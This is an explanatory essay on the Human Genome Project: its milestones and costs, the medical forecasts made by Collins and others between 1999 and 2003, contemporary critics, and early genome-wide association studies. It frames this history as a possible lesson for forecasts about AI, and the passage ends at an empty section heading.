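# The Human Genome Project's medical promises and biologists' distrust of AI forecasts

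## What the Human Genome Project was and what it set out to do

The Human Genome Project was a public international effort, running from 1990 to 2003, to read the whole human DNA sequence. Twenty research centers in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States did the work, and they finished two years early. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy supplied most of the money, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, was the other large funder. In 2000 political and scientific leaders said the sequence would soon transform genomic medicine, the use of a person's DNA or of knowledge about human DNA to predict, diagnose or treat disease. Much of what they promised came late, in narrower form or not at all.

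Some biologists and drug developers who lived through the Human Genome Project now argue that forecasts of AI changing the world within a few years should be treated as skeptically as the genome forecasts should have been. Their argument holds only if the genome forecasts really failed and AI is similar enough to the genome project for that failure to tell us something about AI forecasts.

### The genetic terms

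DNA is the long molecule in which cells store inherited information. It is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T, and the information lies in their order. The three bases GAG, for example, are the code for glutamic acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its bases.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a working product, usually a protein. One human gene, for example, holds the instructions for beta-globin, a part of the hemoglobin that carries oxygen in the blood. The genome is all of an organism's DNA. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the branch of NIH that led the agency's share of the project, puts the human genome at about 3 billion bases. Each person has about 6 billion, because we inherit one copy of the genome from each parent. Only about 1.5 percent of the human genome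 directly encodes proteins, Eric Green, then NHGRI's director, said in the Science News interview *How the Human Genome Project revolutionized understanding of our DNA*. A larger share controls when, where and how strongly genes are active.

A variant is a place in the DNA where people differ. A single base near the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, largely determines whether many Europeans can still digest milk as adults. Other variants are whole stretches of DNA that some people lack or have twice.

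Sickle cell disease is the standard example of a single-gene disease, a disease caused mainly by a change in one gene. The change is in the beta-globin gene, where GTG replaces the usual GAG. The altered protein makes red blood cells stiffen and bend, and a child who inherits the change from both parents has the disease. Type 2 diabetes, by contrast, is a common disease. Many genetic variants each shift the risk a little, and weight, diet and age also matter.

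Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies put it at around 80 percent for adult height in rich countries, which does not mean that genes supply 80 percent of any one person's height. If half the children in a country went hungry, food would account for more of the differences in height and heritability would fall. Researchers also cannot tell from high heritability which variants are responsible. They later looked for those variants with genome-wide association studies, which compare very many variants between people with and without a disease.

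### Fifteen years and three billion dollars

Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, convened the first serious discussion of sequencing the human genome in 1985. Many biologists thought the idea crazy or premature, according to *The Human Genome Project*, an April 2003 retrospective by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who ran the work at NIH, the Wellcome Trust and the Department of Energy. Science News reporter Tina Hesman Saey remembered her professors at the University of Nebraska saying that it could never happen and would cost far too much. Green, whose laboratory was among the first to get project money, told her that the group had "really no idea how we were going to pull it off." The early doubters were experts too, but they were wrong about whether the project was technically feasible.

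In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a 15-year project at about $200 million a year, or $3 billion in all. That was a huge budget for biology but modest by the standards of physics at the time. Collins and colleagues compared it with the $11 billion projected for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator. The U.S. Department of Energy and National Institutes of Health adopted the same budget and timetable in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). Work under the plan started on October 1, 1990, and was due to finish in 2005.

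The planners expected to find about 100,000 genes, though the real number is nearer 20,000. For the first five years they asked for only 10 million bases of human sequence, about a third of one percent of the genome. They planned to focus first on mapping landmarks along each chromosome and developing cheaper sequencing methods. At their target price of 50 cents per base, reading the genome's 3 billion bases once would cost $1.5 billion.

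### The race with Celera

Mapping went faster than planned, but by February 1999 the centers had still sequenced less than 15 percent of the genome. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer had formed a competitor, Celera Genomics, to sequence the genome in three years. Macmillan's *Why is knowing the sequence of the human genome important?*, a textbook account, gives Celera's planned budget as $300 million.

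The public centers broke the genome into large pieces, worked out where each piece belonged, and then sequenced the pieces. Celera cut up the whole genome at random, sequenced the fragments and used computers to find the overlaps, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. In Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*, Eric Lander, who led one of the public centers, compared Celera's method to shredding many copies of a book and rebuilding one copy sentence by sentence. By that comparison, the public centers sorted the book into chapters before shredding it. Most geneticists expected the shotgun method to fail, because human DNA is full of near-identical repeats that a computer could easily put in the wrong place.

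In September 1998 the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. In *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, Goodman asked Francis Collins, the director of NHGRI, whether this was a reaction to Celera. Collins conceded that the private plans had had a "crystallizing effect" but said that the public centers would have gone ahead anyway. This is believable, because they were already about two years ahead of schedule. The next acceleration is harder to separate from the rivalry. In early 1999 Collins proposed bringing a rough "working draft" forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000, which meant raising output about tenfold within months. Collins and colleagues cite both the draft's usefulness for finding disease genes and the fear that Celera might leave the world with a human sequence available only by paid subscription.

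By January 2000 the project's centers were together reading 1,000 bases a second, around the clock. In the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories had needed a day to read that many.

Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy then brokered a joint announcement, and on June 26, 2000 both teams stood beside President Bill Clinton at the White House. The date owed more to the negotiation than to the state of the data. David Haussler, whose group at Santa Cruz had to assemble the public sequence, recalled in Tech Brew's *The Human Genome Project’s legacy is still yielding new advances* that a month earlier there was only a "pile of DNA" fragments. Jim Kent, a graduate student there, wrote 20,000 lines of code in four weeks to put them in order. Celera's computers completed their first assembly three days before the ceremony. Green later concluded that the shotgun method did speed up the work,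 and that it succeeded because the slow public mapping had given Celera a framework for placing the fragments.

### What "finished" meant

The June 2000 draft covered about 90 percent of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps, according to NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project*. In April 2003 the project announced a finished sequence that covered 92 percent of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps and far fewer errors than the draft.

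The project was called finished with 92 percent of the genome sequenced, under a definition set in advance. Goodman reported in 1998 that the advisers wanted one because they feared that someone would otherwise simply declare victory in 2003. They settled on the part of human DNA that laboratories could stably copy and sequence with the technology of the time. This left out highly repetitive regions, such as those around the middle of each chromosome. A separate group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, filled the last gaps in March 2022. That was 17 years late if the goal was literally "the whole genome", but the project was two years early by the planners' own definition, which is the fairer test.

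The rest of the technical record is just as strong. These are the main measurable goals and results, from Collins and colleagues and from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*:

| Area | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
| Sequencing capacity | 500 million bases a year, at under 25 cents each | over 1.4 billion a year, at under 9 cents each | November 2002 |
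| Single-base variants mapped | 100,000 | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
| Sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | at least 98%, at the same accuracy | April 2003 |

The planners added some of these goals, including the one for variants, only in the 1998 plan, when they could already see how fast the work was going. The 2005 deadline was a real forecast because it was set 15 years ahead.

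Whether the project also came in under budget seems to depend on how its costs are adjusted for inflation. NHGRI gives the American cost as about $2.7 billion, against the $3 billion planned, but the yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* total about $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003. Inflation probably explains most of the difference, since Lab Manager describes the $2.7 billion as being in 1991 dollars. Much of the money paid for things other than human sequencing, including the genomes of the mouse and the fruit fly, new instruments, and research on ethics. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence by itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

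### The price of a genome since 2001

Sequencing costs later fell by much more than the original goals called for. The figures below come from NHGRI, which has tracked spending at the sequencing centers it funds. The first and last come by way of DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*.

| Year | Cost of one human genome |
|---|---|
| 2001 | over $95 million |
| 2006 | about $14 million |
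| mid-2015 | just above $4,000 |
| late 2015 | under $1,500 |
| 2022 | $525 |

The price fell by a factor of about 180,000 in 21 years. If it had only kept pace with computing power, which by the usual rule of thumb doubles every two years, it would have fallen to about $65,000. Most of the gap opened after January 2008, when, as NHGRI notes, its centers switched to a new generation of machines. The series counts labor, chemicals, equipment and overheads. It leaves out the later work of finding variants and interpreting what they mean, which is the part a doctor needs.

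The official figures end in 2022, which in July 2026 was still the last year in Our World in Data's copy of the institute's data, *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023). The only figures for 2026 come from companies and researchers, and they may not count the same things. Albert (2026) reported in *The $60 genome and the commoditization of NGS* that Ultima Genomics had announced a $60 genome. The biophysicist Xie Xiaoliang, writing in People's Daily's *人类基因组序列草图发表25年 这本生命“天书”有什么奥妙* (2026), put the cost with a Chinese team's technique at several hundred yuan, or less than $150. Consumers could have their genome sequenced and interpreted for $599, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (2026).

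The same report covers a more demanding product, the first complete genome of a living person with both parental sets of chromosomes assembled separately, which the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published in August 2026. Adam Phillippy, a senior author, put the cost of such a genome at about $5,000 and compared it with roughly $5 billion in today's money for the Human Genome Project, a millionfold drop. His comparison divides the cost of a whole research program, including work on mice and ethics, by the price of one genome, so the 180,000 figure, which is still astonishing, is the better one.

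### Two kinds of forecast

The 1990 plan contained both a milestone forecast, which gives a date for reaching a technical goal, and a consequence forecast, which predicts what reaching the goal will do in the world. The milestone forecast was a human sequence in about 15 years, for about $200 million a year, and anyone could check it. For the consequence forecast, the planners wrote that the information would help to "understand and eventually treat" many of the more than 4,000 known genetic diseases, but they gave no date or number of treatments. Clinton made another consequence forecast in June 2000, when he predicted a revolution in medicine.

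The project's managers controlled most of what the milestone depended on. They could buy machines, move money from slow centers to fast ones, and count the finished bases every week. Nobody had that kind of control over how diabetes works or whether a drug would succeed in patients. So a good record of forecasting milestones is weak evidence of skill at forecasting their consequences, and vice versa. The genome's planners were too cautious in their milestone forecasts.

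Biologists who bring up the Human Genome Project in arguments about AI are using what forecasters call reference-class reasoning, which means estimating the odds for a new case from a set of past cases. For example, a family planning a new kitchen will probably get a better estimate from how long the builder's last ten kitchens took than from the builder's own schedule. The genome project is a single case, so it can show that a confident medical forecast from leading scientists can go wrong, but not how often that happens. It counts against the forecasters when grouped with medical revolutions that experts announced in advance, but in their favor when grouped with large technical projects that had a published deadline.

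## 1990 to 2003: what was promised, by whom and for when

The 1990 plan contained few medical promises and set no dates for them. Most of the dated promises came between 1999 and 2003, as the sequence neared completion, and Francis Collins made most of them. In lectures, articles and testimony, he told doctors, business leaders and Congress what genomic medicine would look like in 2010 and 2020. Politicians made more famous and more sweeping promises, but set no deadlines.

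### The speeches of June 26, 2000

Clinton's central claim at the White House was that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases." He said doctors would be increasingly able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years" by targeting their genetic causes. He also called it conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know the word "cancer" only as the name of a constellation (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000).

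The promise of cures "in coming years" had no deadline. Clinton hedged it a little, saying that the effect would be greater on children's lives than on their parents' and that much hard work remained. The only firm date in his speech was for the technical work, a nearly error-free sequence within three years, and the project met it. He gave no dates for the steps after that, which were to find every gene, learn what each one did and "rapidly" turn the knowledge into treatments.

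Tony Blair, the British prime minister, joined by satellite from London and called the draft a revolution in medical science that would far surpass the discovery of antibiotics. That was a high standard, since penicillin had gone from its first patients to mass use in about four years in the 1940s. Blair expected "massive advances" against cancer and hereditary diseases, also without giving a date.

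Some of the most extravagant lines that day were jokes. Clinton said that the life expectancy of Blair's newborn son had just gone up by about 25 years, and he closed by imagining everyone living to 150. *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome* (2000), the official text in the Public Papers of the Presidents, records laughter both times, so judging these lines as forecasts would be unfair.

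Craig Venter of Celera said that about 2,000 Americans died of cancer every day and that there was "at least the potential" to bring cancer deaths down to zero "during our lifetimes." According to the White House transcript, he said this depended on the government continuing to pay for basic science and on companies turning the discoveries into medicines. Venter was serious, but he was describing a possibility, which is weaker than a prediction, even though he specified zero deaths rather than far fewer.

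Collins gave the most careful speech of the four. The day before, he had attended the funeral of his sister-in-law, who died of breast cancer, and he said the promise of the genome had come too late for her. He called for faster work on cures but did not say when any would arrive.

Within the hour, a reporter at the press briefing asked when the big breakthroughs might start. According to the White House (2000) transcript, Venter hoped to see some results in the next few years. He warned that the diseases people cared about most could take longer, because scientists first had to learn how 50,000 or so genes worked together. He said interpreting the sequence would take most of the century. Collins gave the only dated answer, predicting that within ten years anyone in the room would be able to find out through testing which conditions they were at increased genetic risk for.

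Television viewers heard little of this caution that evening. PBS NewsHour's *Genome Unraveled* (2000) replayed Clinton's and Blair's boldest lines and added, without naming a source, that by some estimates 10,000 or more new drugs derived from genetic discoveries could reach the market "in coming years." By comparison, American regulators had approved fewer than 1,500 distinct drugs in the twentieth century.

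### The imagined patient of 2010

Collins had already given his most detailed forecast a year earlier. On May 8, 1999, he gave the Shattuck Lecture at the annual meeting of the Massachusetts Medical Society, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed it that July as *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999). He thought many doctors were puzzled about how genetics would affect their daily work, so he described a visit to the doctor in 2010.

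The patient is John, a 23-year-old college graduate. A medical examination for a job has found a high cholesterol level of 255 milligrams per deciliter. He feels well but has smoked a pack a day for six years. A computer program takes his family history, and his doctor notices that heart attacks run on his father's side and that his father died at 48.

The doctor offers John a set of genetic tests. After another computer program has explained the risks and benefits, he agrees to 15 tests, all for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent. He turns down 10 more for illnesses with no proven prevention. The clinic sends off a swab from his cheek, and the results come back in a week. John then meets the doctor and a genetic nurse to discuss the conditions for which his risk is more than double or less than half the average.

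Collins gave each of John's results as a relative risk, which compares him with the average person, and as a lifetime risk. The table below also includes the average person's lifetime risk, calculated by dividing John's lifetime risk by his relative risk.

| Condition | Relative risk | John's lifetime risk | Implied average risk | What John does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.4 | 7% | about 18% | nothing |
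| Alzheimer's disease | 0.3 | 10% | about 33% | nothing |
| Coronary artery disease | 2.5 | 70% | 28% | takes preventive drugs chosen to suit his genes |
| Colon cancer | 4 | 23% | about 6% | plans a colonoscopy every year from age 45 |
| Lung cancer | 6 | 40% | about 7% | joins a support group and quits smoking |

The drugs lower John's cholesterol and risk of heart disease to normal. The lung cancer result frightens him into quitting smoking, at what Collins called a "teachable moment."

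A doctor in 1999 could already see that John should stop smoking and lower his cholesterol. The genetic tests add the choice of drug, the colonoscopies and, above all, the fright. Much of the benefit therefore depends on a guess that people will change their habits when a genetic test shows they are at risk.

John's risks are also surprisingly large. Collins told his audience that common diseases come from environment, lifestyle and "the small effects of many genes," and that sorting out the genetic part was still a formidable task. Yet John's sixfold risk of lung cancer comes from a single gene, and his fourfold risk of colon cancer comes from two, one of which Collins had made up. Collins labeled the made-up genes as hypothetical, but the sizes of the effects were hypothetical too. The whole visit depends on those large effects, because John and the nurse would have had nothing to discuss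 if his risk of lung cancer had been 1.1 times the average.

The same lecture contained a good reason for doubt. Hereditary hemochromatosis makes the body store too much iron, which can destroy the liver and heart. It affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent, and one small change in one gene explains most cases. Regular blood draws treat it cheaply and effectively. The disease looks well suited to genetic screening, but many people with the change never fall ill, and in 1999 nobody could tell which ones would. Collins concluded that doctors should not yet screen the population for it. Since even the easiest case was not ready, it was bold to predict a panel of 15 tests for much more complicated diseases within 11 years.

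Collins presented John as a hypothetical case, so it is debatable how literally to take him. Collins also attached conditions. Laws would have to protect people against misuse of their genetic information, and family doctors, most of whom had never had an hour of training in genetics, would have to learn it. The number of tests was surely for illustration, but Collins did choose the year, and he described the kind of medicine he expected by then. That medicine was preventive, since John has no disease to cure. A figure in the lecture puts new drugs and gene therapy (treatment that puts working genes into a patient's cells) at the end of the process. According to its caption, they will generally need "many more years of intensive research."

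### The written forecasts for 2010 and 2020

In the year of the White House ceremony, Collins put a shorter list of predictions for 2010 on a slide, which *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) reprints word for word. He predicted that by 2010 there would be predictive tests for a dozen conditions and ways to reduce the risk of several of them. Many family doctors would have begun to practice genetic medicine. Clinics would widely offer genetic testing of embryos before implantation, and its limits would be fiercely debated. The United States would have banned genetic discrimination, but access to genetic medicine would still be unequal. These predictions were much more modest than the future Collins described for John, and anyone could check most of them.

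The forecasts then reached further ahead. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) predicted in the American Medical Association's journal that genetic prediction of disease and of drug response would reach the medical mainstream "in the next decade or so." They expected "designer drugs," aimed at molecular processes that genetic research had linked to a disease, to follow soon after. The forecast carried great authority because Victor McKusick, of Johns Hopkins University, had founded the standard catalog of human genetic diseases.

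In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, a plain-language version, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian gave more dates. They said researchers would begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses in five to seven years. By 2020, designer drugs would be coming onto the market for diabetes, high blood pressure, mental illness and many other conditions. Laboratories would probably be cataloging the faulty genes in every tumor, and doctors would choose the treatment to match. They were less optimistic about gene therapy, which had repeatedly disappointed and needed safer ways of getting genes into the body.

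In early 2003, Collins repeated most of this for political and business leaders in Global Agenda, a magazine for the World Economic Forum. He added that learning about a genetic risk does people little good if medicine can do nothing about it.

On May 22, 2003, five weeks after the project announced the finished sequence, Collins told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Genomics* (Collins, 2003) that predictive tests would exist for many common conditions within ten years. He said that by 2020 there would probably be designer drugs for diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and high blood pressure, and doctors would have transformed the treatment of mental illness. He admitted that predicting the future was "somewhat risky" and that his vision would need major breakthroughs in technology and knowledge.

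*Genetic predictions*, an undated news summary from Progress Educational Trust, credits Collins with the longest-range forecast, an average lifespan of 90 years by 2030. The forecast survives only secondhand.

These are the medical forecasts that came with a date, in order of deadline:

| Forecast | Who and when | Due |
|---|---|---|
| First genes for some of the most common illnesses | Collins and colleagues, about 2000 | about 2005 to 2007 |
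| 15 tests for preventable illnesses, 10 for others, and drugs chosen to suit the patient's genes | Collins, May 1999 | 2010 |
| Tests for a dozen conditions, with ways to lower the risk for several | Collins's slide of 2000, in Collins | 2010 |
| Anyone can learn which conditions they are at increased risk for | Collins at the White House, June 2000 | 2010 |
| Validated tests for up to a dozen common conditions | Collins in Global Agenda, early 2003 | 2010 |
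| Genetic prediction of disease and drug response in mainstream medicine | Collins and McKusick, February 2001 | about 2011 |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | Collins to Congress, May 2003 | 2013 |
| Designer drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness; a genetic profile of every tumor | Collins and colleagues, about 2000 | 2020 |
| Designer drugs for diabetes, Alzheimer's and high blood pressure; treatment of mental illness transformed | Collins to Congress, May 2003 | 2020 |
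| A genetic profile, and treatment to match, for all cancer patients | Collins in Global Agenda, early 2003 | about 2023 |
| Average lifespan of 90 years | Collins, according to Progress Educational Trust | 2030 |

Collins consistently expected tests in about ten years and drugs in about twenty. He mostly forecast that something would exist or be available, which is much easier to achieve than making people healthier. It is also hard to judge whether a forecast about "many common conditions" came true. The forecast that treatment of mental illness would be transformed is the boldest for 2020, because it is about what happens to patients.

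The forecasts did not become more modest as the evidence came in. Between 2000 and 2003, Alzheimer's disease joined the list of conditions predicted to have designer drugs by 2020. When Collins said "the next ten years" in his testimony, he may have been moving the date for predictive tests from 2010 to 2013, but he had still used 2010 in the magazine article a few months earlier, so the phrase may just have been a round number.

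In a September 2010 interview with Big Think, Collins complained about a "wave of cynicism" around the tenth anniversary of the draft. He said that nobody who understood the path from basic discovery to the clinic could have promised that medicine would be completely overturned within a year or two, and he hoped he never had. The record supports him, since the shortest deadline in the table is five years, and that was for finding genes. But his defense doesn't address his own forecasts, which were for ten and twenty years. He also wrote that year that Clinton had been wise to leave out timetables, which is true if the aim was to avoid making a wrong prediction.

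### Why the forecasts seemed reasonable

In the 1990s geneticists were very good at finding the genes behind single-gene diseases. Their main method was positional cloning. Researchers collect DNA from families in which a disease keeps recurring, and look for markers that the sick relatives share and the healthy ones lack. These markers show roughly where on the chromosomes the faulty gene lies. The researchers then search the genes in that region for the mutation, without needing to know beforehand what the gene does.

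By 1990 researchers had used this method to find fewer than 10 disease genes. By 1997 they had found over 100, thanks largely to the maps the Human Genome Project was producing. Collins had helped find the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, after about ten years of work by perhaps 100 investigators. At the White House briefing he estimated that one young researcher with the new database could now do the same job in a couple of weeks. Anyone who had seen this progress had good reason to expect it to continue.

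In his Shattuck Lecture, Collins argued that studying families with rare inherited forms of a common disease could reveal drug targets for other patients. He used the example of families with early Parkinson's disease, in whom researchers had traced the cause to a region of chromosome 4 that held about 100 genes. One of these was already known to make alpha-synuclein, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Within months the researchers had shown that a change in this gene caused the disease in those families. The protein was also found in the characteristic brain deposits of virtually all Parkinson's patients, most of whom do not have the change.

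He knew that family studies would not be enough for diseases like diabetes, where each variant has only a weak effect. The plan was to catalog hundreds of thousands of common variants and then run genome-wide association studies on them. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian said researchers expected five to ten genes to be involved in diabetes, "and perhaps more." If ten genes explain most of the inherited risk, a test panel like John's is feasible, and each gene is a serious lead for drug developers. The more genes share that risk, the less useful each one is to a doctor or a drug company.

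Collins's favorite example of the step from gene to drug was STI-571, later sold as Gleevec. In chronic myelogenous leukemia, pieces of two chromosomes fuse and produce an abnormal protein that drives the cancer. STI-571 blocks that protein, and it had given dramatic results in early trials. The drug was a success, but this leukemia has one main genetic cause, which makes it more like sickle cell disease than diabetes.

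The Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true* later argued that Collins had assumed tight causal links between DNA and the common diseases that kill most people. That is a fair description of John's test results, but it is a little unfair to Collins's lecture, in which he said that the individual effects would be small.

### Public money and private investors

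The people making the promises also needed money, and an official who depends on Congress for funding can hardly say that the benefits may take 40 years. Collins ran a government agency whose budget came from Congress every year, and Congress had paid for the genome because it expected better health. In May 2003 he testified at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing subtitled "Decoding Our Federal Investment in Genomic Research" (*The National Institutes of Health*, 2003). In other testimony that year, NIH (2003) thanked legislators for recently doubling its budget and said that the money must lead to "tangible benefits that touch the lives of everyone."

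Venter said at the White House that Celera's parent company had invested more than $1 billion in Celera and the sequencing machines. Celera sold access to its data by subscription and planned to make its profits by helping drug companies such as Pfizer, Novartis and Amgen interpret the genome. It had applied for about two dozen patents on genes that its partners considered essential for new treatments. The business made sense only if genes led to drugs fairly soon. Clinton called biotechnology companies "absolutely essential" and said his administration would help them make long-term investments.

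None of this shows that the forecasts were insincere. Collins told Congress much the same as he told the Massachusetts doctors, who did not control his funding. He also kept attaching dates to his forecasts, which someone interested only in selling the project would have avoided. The incentives probably influenced what people left out more than what they said. Nobody on the stage in June 2000 had much to gain from explaining how often promising drugs fail.

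### The doubters of 1999 to 2001

Muin Khoury, who headed the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, replied to the Shattuck Lecture by asking where the numbers in John's report would come from. Geneticists usually estimated risks from families with many cases of a disease. Such families may also share other harmful genes and habits, so the estimates tend to be too high. Khoury cited recent studies that had shown this for BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, and for the best-known risk gene for Alzheimer's.

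To give John an accurate figure for his risk, researchers would have to study large numbers of ordinary people, with and without each variant, and count how many fell ill. They would also have to test whether getting the results helped patients. Khoury saw little investment in such studies. Without them, he wrote, sound policy on genetic tests would not be possible by 2010, even if all the ethical and legal problems were solved. His forecast also named a year, and it contradicted Collins's. Khoury had an interest in saying this, since his office was promoting the kind of research he was asking for, but his point about inflated risks still holds.

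Neil Holtzman of Johns Hopkins and Theresa Marteau, a health psychologist in London, went further. Two and a half weeks after the White House ceremony, they asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether genetics would revolutionize medicine, and answered mostly no. They argued that genetic tests are useful for rare disorders in which the variant almost always leads to the disease. In common diseases, most carriers of a risky variant stay healthy, the added risk is small, and doctors have few treatments they can match to a person's genes.

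If 5 percent of people get a certain disease, and a fifth of the population carries a variant that raises the risk by half, carriers have a risk of about 6.8 percent, against 4.5 percent for everyone else. If doctors gave every carrier preventive treatment, about 93 out of 100 of those treated would never have gotten the disease anyway. Nearly three quarters of cases would occur among people who had tested negative for the variant.

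Khoury's office, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, took up the same question in its *Public Health Perspective Series* in December 2000 and answered "Yes, but." It accepted Holtzman and Marteau's account of the present but was more hopeful about the future, because it thought combinations of genes and environment would predict disease better than single genes could. Researchers would first have to study thousands of genes, and the office did not say how long that would take.

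The British geneticist Steve Jones challenged the assumption that finding a gene would lead to a treatment. His report *Genetics in Medicine* (Jones, 2000), written for people who buy health care for governments and employers, was published in the month of the White House ceremony. In it he wrote that geneticists had been making promises for twenty years and had kept few of them. Scientists had known the error behind sickle cell disease for 50 years, yet the available treatments had come from ordinary trial and error in the clinic. The genes for Huntington's disease and muscular dystrophy were among the first identified, and those discoveries had not led to treatments either.

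This is the most damaging objection, because it applies even if the rest of Collins's forecast comes true. The optimists argued that genetics would succeed against common diseases as it had against single-gene diseases, but for most single-gene diseases researchers had only found the gene and developed a test. Jones expected genetics to be used more for diagnosis than for cure. He also pointed out that the gap in life span between the richest and poorest people in Britain was 11 years, far more than he thought DNA could account for.

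Jones did see real prospects for drugs that target cancer cells, and Gleevec soon proved him right. But Gleevec's history also supports his warning about speed. In 1960, researchers in Philadelphia first saw the abnormal chromosome behind the leukemia that Gleevec treats, and the drug did not reach the market until 2001.

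## 2003 to 2012: why the sequence did not explain common disease

In 2003 researchers had a finished human sequence but very few confirmed variants for common diseases. Family studies had worked well for cystic fibrosis but mostly failed for diabetes and heart disease, because relatives who share a variant that raises the risk only slightly often don't share the disease. Collins and his colleagues had expected genome-wide association studies to find such variants in perhaps five to ten diabetes genes. The studies found far more variants than expected, with far weaker effects. By 2024 an international team had linked 611 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes.

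### How a genome-wide association study works

Researchers collect DNA from people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls), and look for variants that are more common among the cases. They don't have to guess beforehand which genes matter, or read whole genomes, which nobody could have afforded at the time. We inherit DNA in long blocks, so variants that lie close together are usually inherited together, and researchers can read one in place of its neighbors. According to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics* (2012), adjacent variants in a well-chosen set of a million correlate above 0.95, so reading those in between adds little.

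The blocks had to be mapped first, so the HapMap Project recorded 3.5 million variants in 270 people (Collins, *Looking Back, Looking Forward*, 2013). Other researchers used its data to develop chips that test hundreds of thousands of variants at once.

The first success came in 2005, for age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in older people. Researchers compared only 96 cases with 50 controls and found a variant in the gene for complement factor H, a protein involved in inflammation that nobody had connected with the disease. A study this small could succeed only because the variant's effect was very large, and few variants found later had effects of that size.

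The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which brought together 50 British research groups, ran the study that set the pattern for later ones. The study cost £9 million and took two years, according to the Sanger Institute's *Largest ever study of genetics of common diseases* (2007). The consortium recruited about 2,000 patients with each of seven diseases: bipolar disorder, coronary artery disease, Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel), high blood pressure, rheumatoid arthritis, type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes. It compared each group with the same 3,000 controls, half of them blood donors and half members of a long-running study of people born in 1958. A chip tested each person's DNA at about 500,000 places. After discarding doubtful samples and readings, the researchers were left with 16,179 people and about 470,000 variants.

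Cases and controls have to come from the same population, or differences in ancestry can be mistaken for causes of disease. DNA around the lactase gene, for example, differs between parts of Britain. If most of the patients had come from one region and most of the controls from another, lactase would have looked like a disease gene. The consortium found 13 stretches of the genome with strong geographical differences, and none of them appeared among its disease results. It also excluded 153 people with non-European ancestry, which made the comparison more reliable but meant that the results applied mainly to white Britons.

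The researchers also had to decide how strong a result must be to be credible. Medical researchers usually accept a result that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose the genome has a million regions, ten of which really affect a disease, and the study has an even chance of detecting each of the ten. At the 5 percent threshold, it would find five true regions and about 50,000 false ones. The consortium therefore counted a result as strong only if chance would produce it less than once in two million tries. At that threshold, the same study would find five true regions and, on average, half a false one. Later studies mostly used a threshold ten times stricter.

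The consortium found 24 strong signals: nine for Crohn's disease, seven for type 1 diabetes, three each for type 2 diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis, and one each for bipolar disorder and coronary artery disease. It found none for high blood pressure. About half the signals confirmed earlier discoveries, and other teams had by then replicated nearly all the new ones they had checked. This was a real advance, because for years geneticists had been announcing disease genes that others could not replicate.

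But the effects were small, except those of a few immune-system genes that researchers already knew about. Each copy of a typical new variant multiplied the odds of disease by 1.2 to 1.5. The researchers warned that these figures were probably too high, because a variant is most likely to pass a strict threshold when chance has exaggerated its effect. *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (2025), a history of the field, describes the results as "distinctly double-edged."

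### What a weak variant tells a doctor

Suppose that 10 percent of people get a disease, and that 30 percent carry a variant that multiplies the odds of getting it by 1.2. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. If *p* is the risk without the variant and *q* the risk with it, then

0.7*p* + 0.3*q* = 0.10 and *q*/(1 − *q*) = 1.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*).

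Solving these gives a risk of 9.5 percent without the variant and 11.2 percent with it. In a town of 10,000 people, the numbers look like this:

| | Carriers | Non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Get the disease | 335 | 665 |
| Stay healthy | 2,665 | 6,335 |
| Risk | 11.2% | 9.5% |

Most carriers never get the disease, as Holtzman and Marteau had warned in 2000. A test is useful to a doctor if it changes what the doctor does. A drug that halves the risk would prevent between five and six cases for every 100 carriers treated, and between four and five for every 100 non-carriers. If the drug is worth its cost and side effects for one group, it is almost certainly worth them for the other.

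The same example shows why the studies had to be so large. About 33.5 percent of people with the disease carry the variant, against 29.6 percent of those without it. In a study with 2,000 cases and 3,000 controls, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in a thousand. That would be a promising result in a study of a single gene, but among half a million variants, chance would produce about 1,500 results at least as strong. The study would need about three times as many people to have an even chance of getting this variant past the British threshold.

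### Adding the variants up

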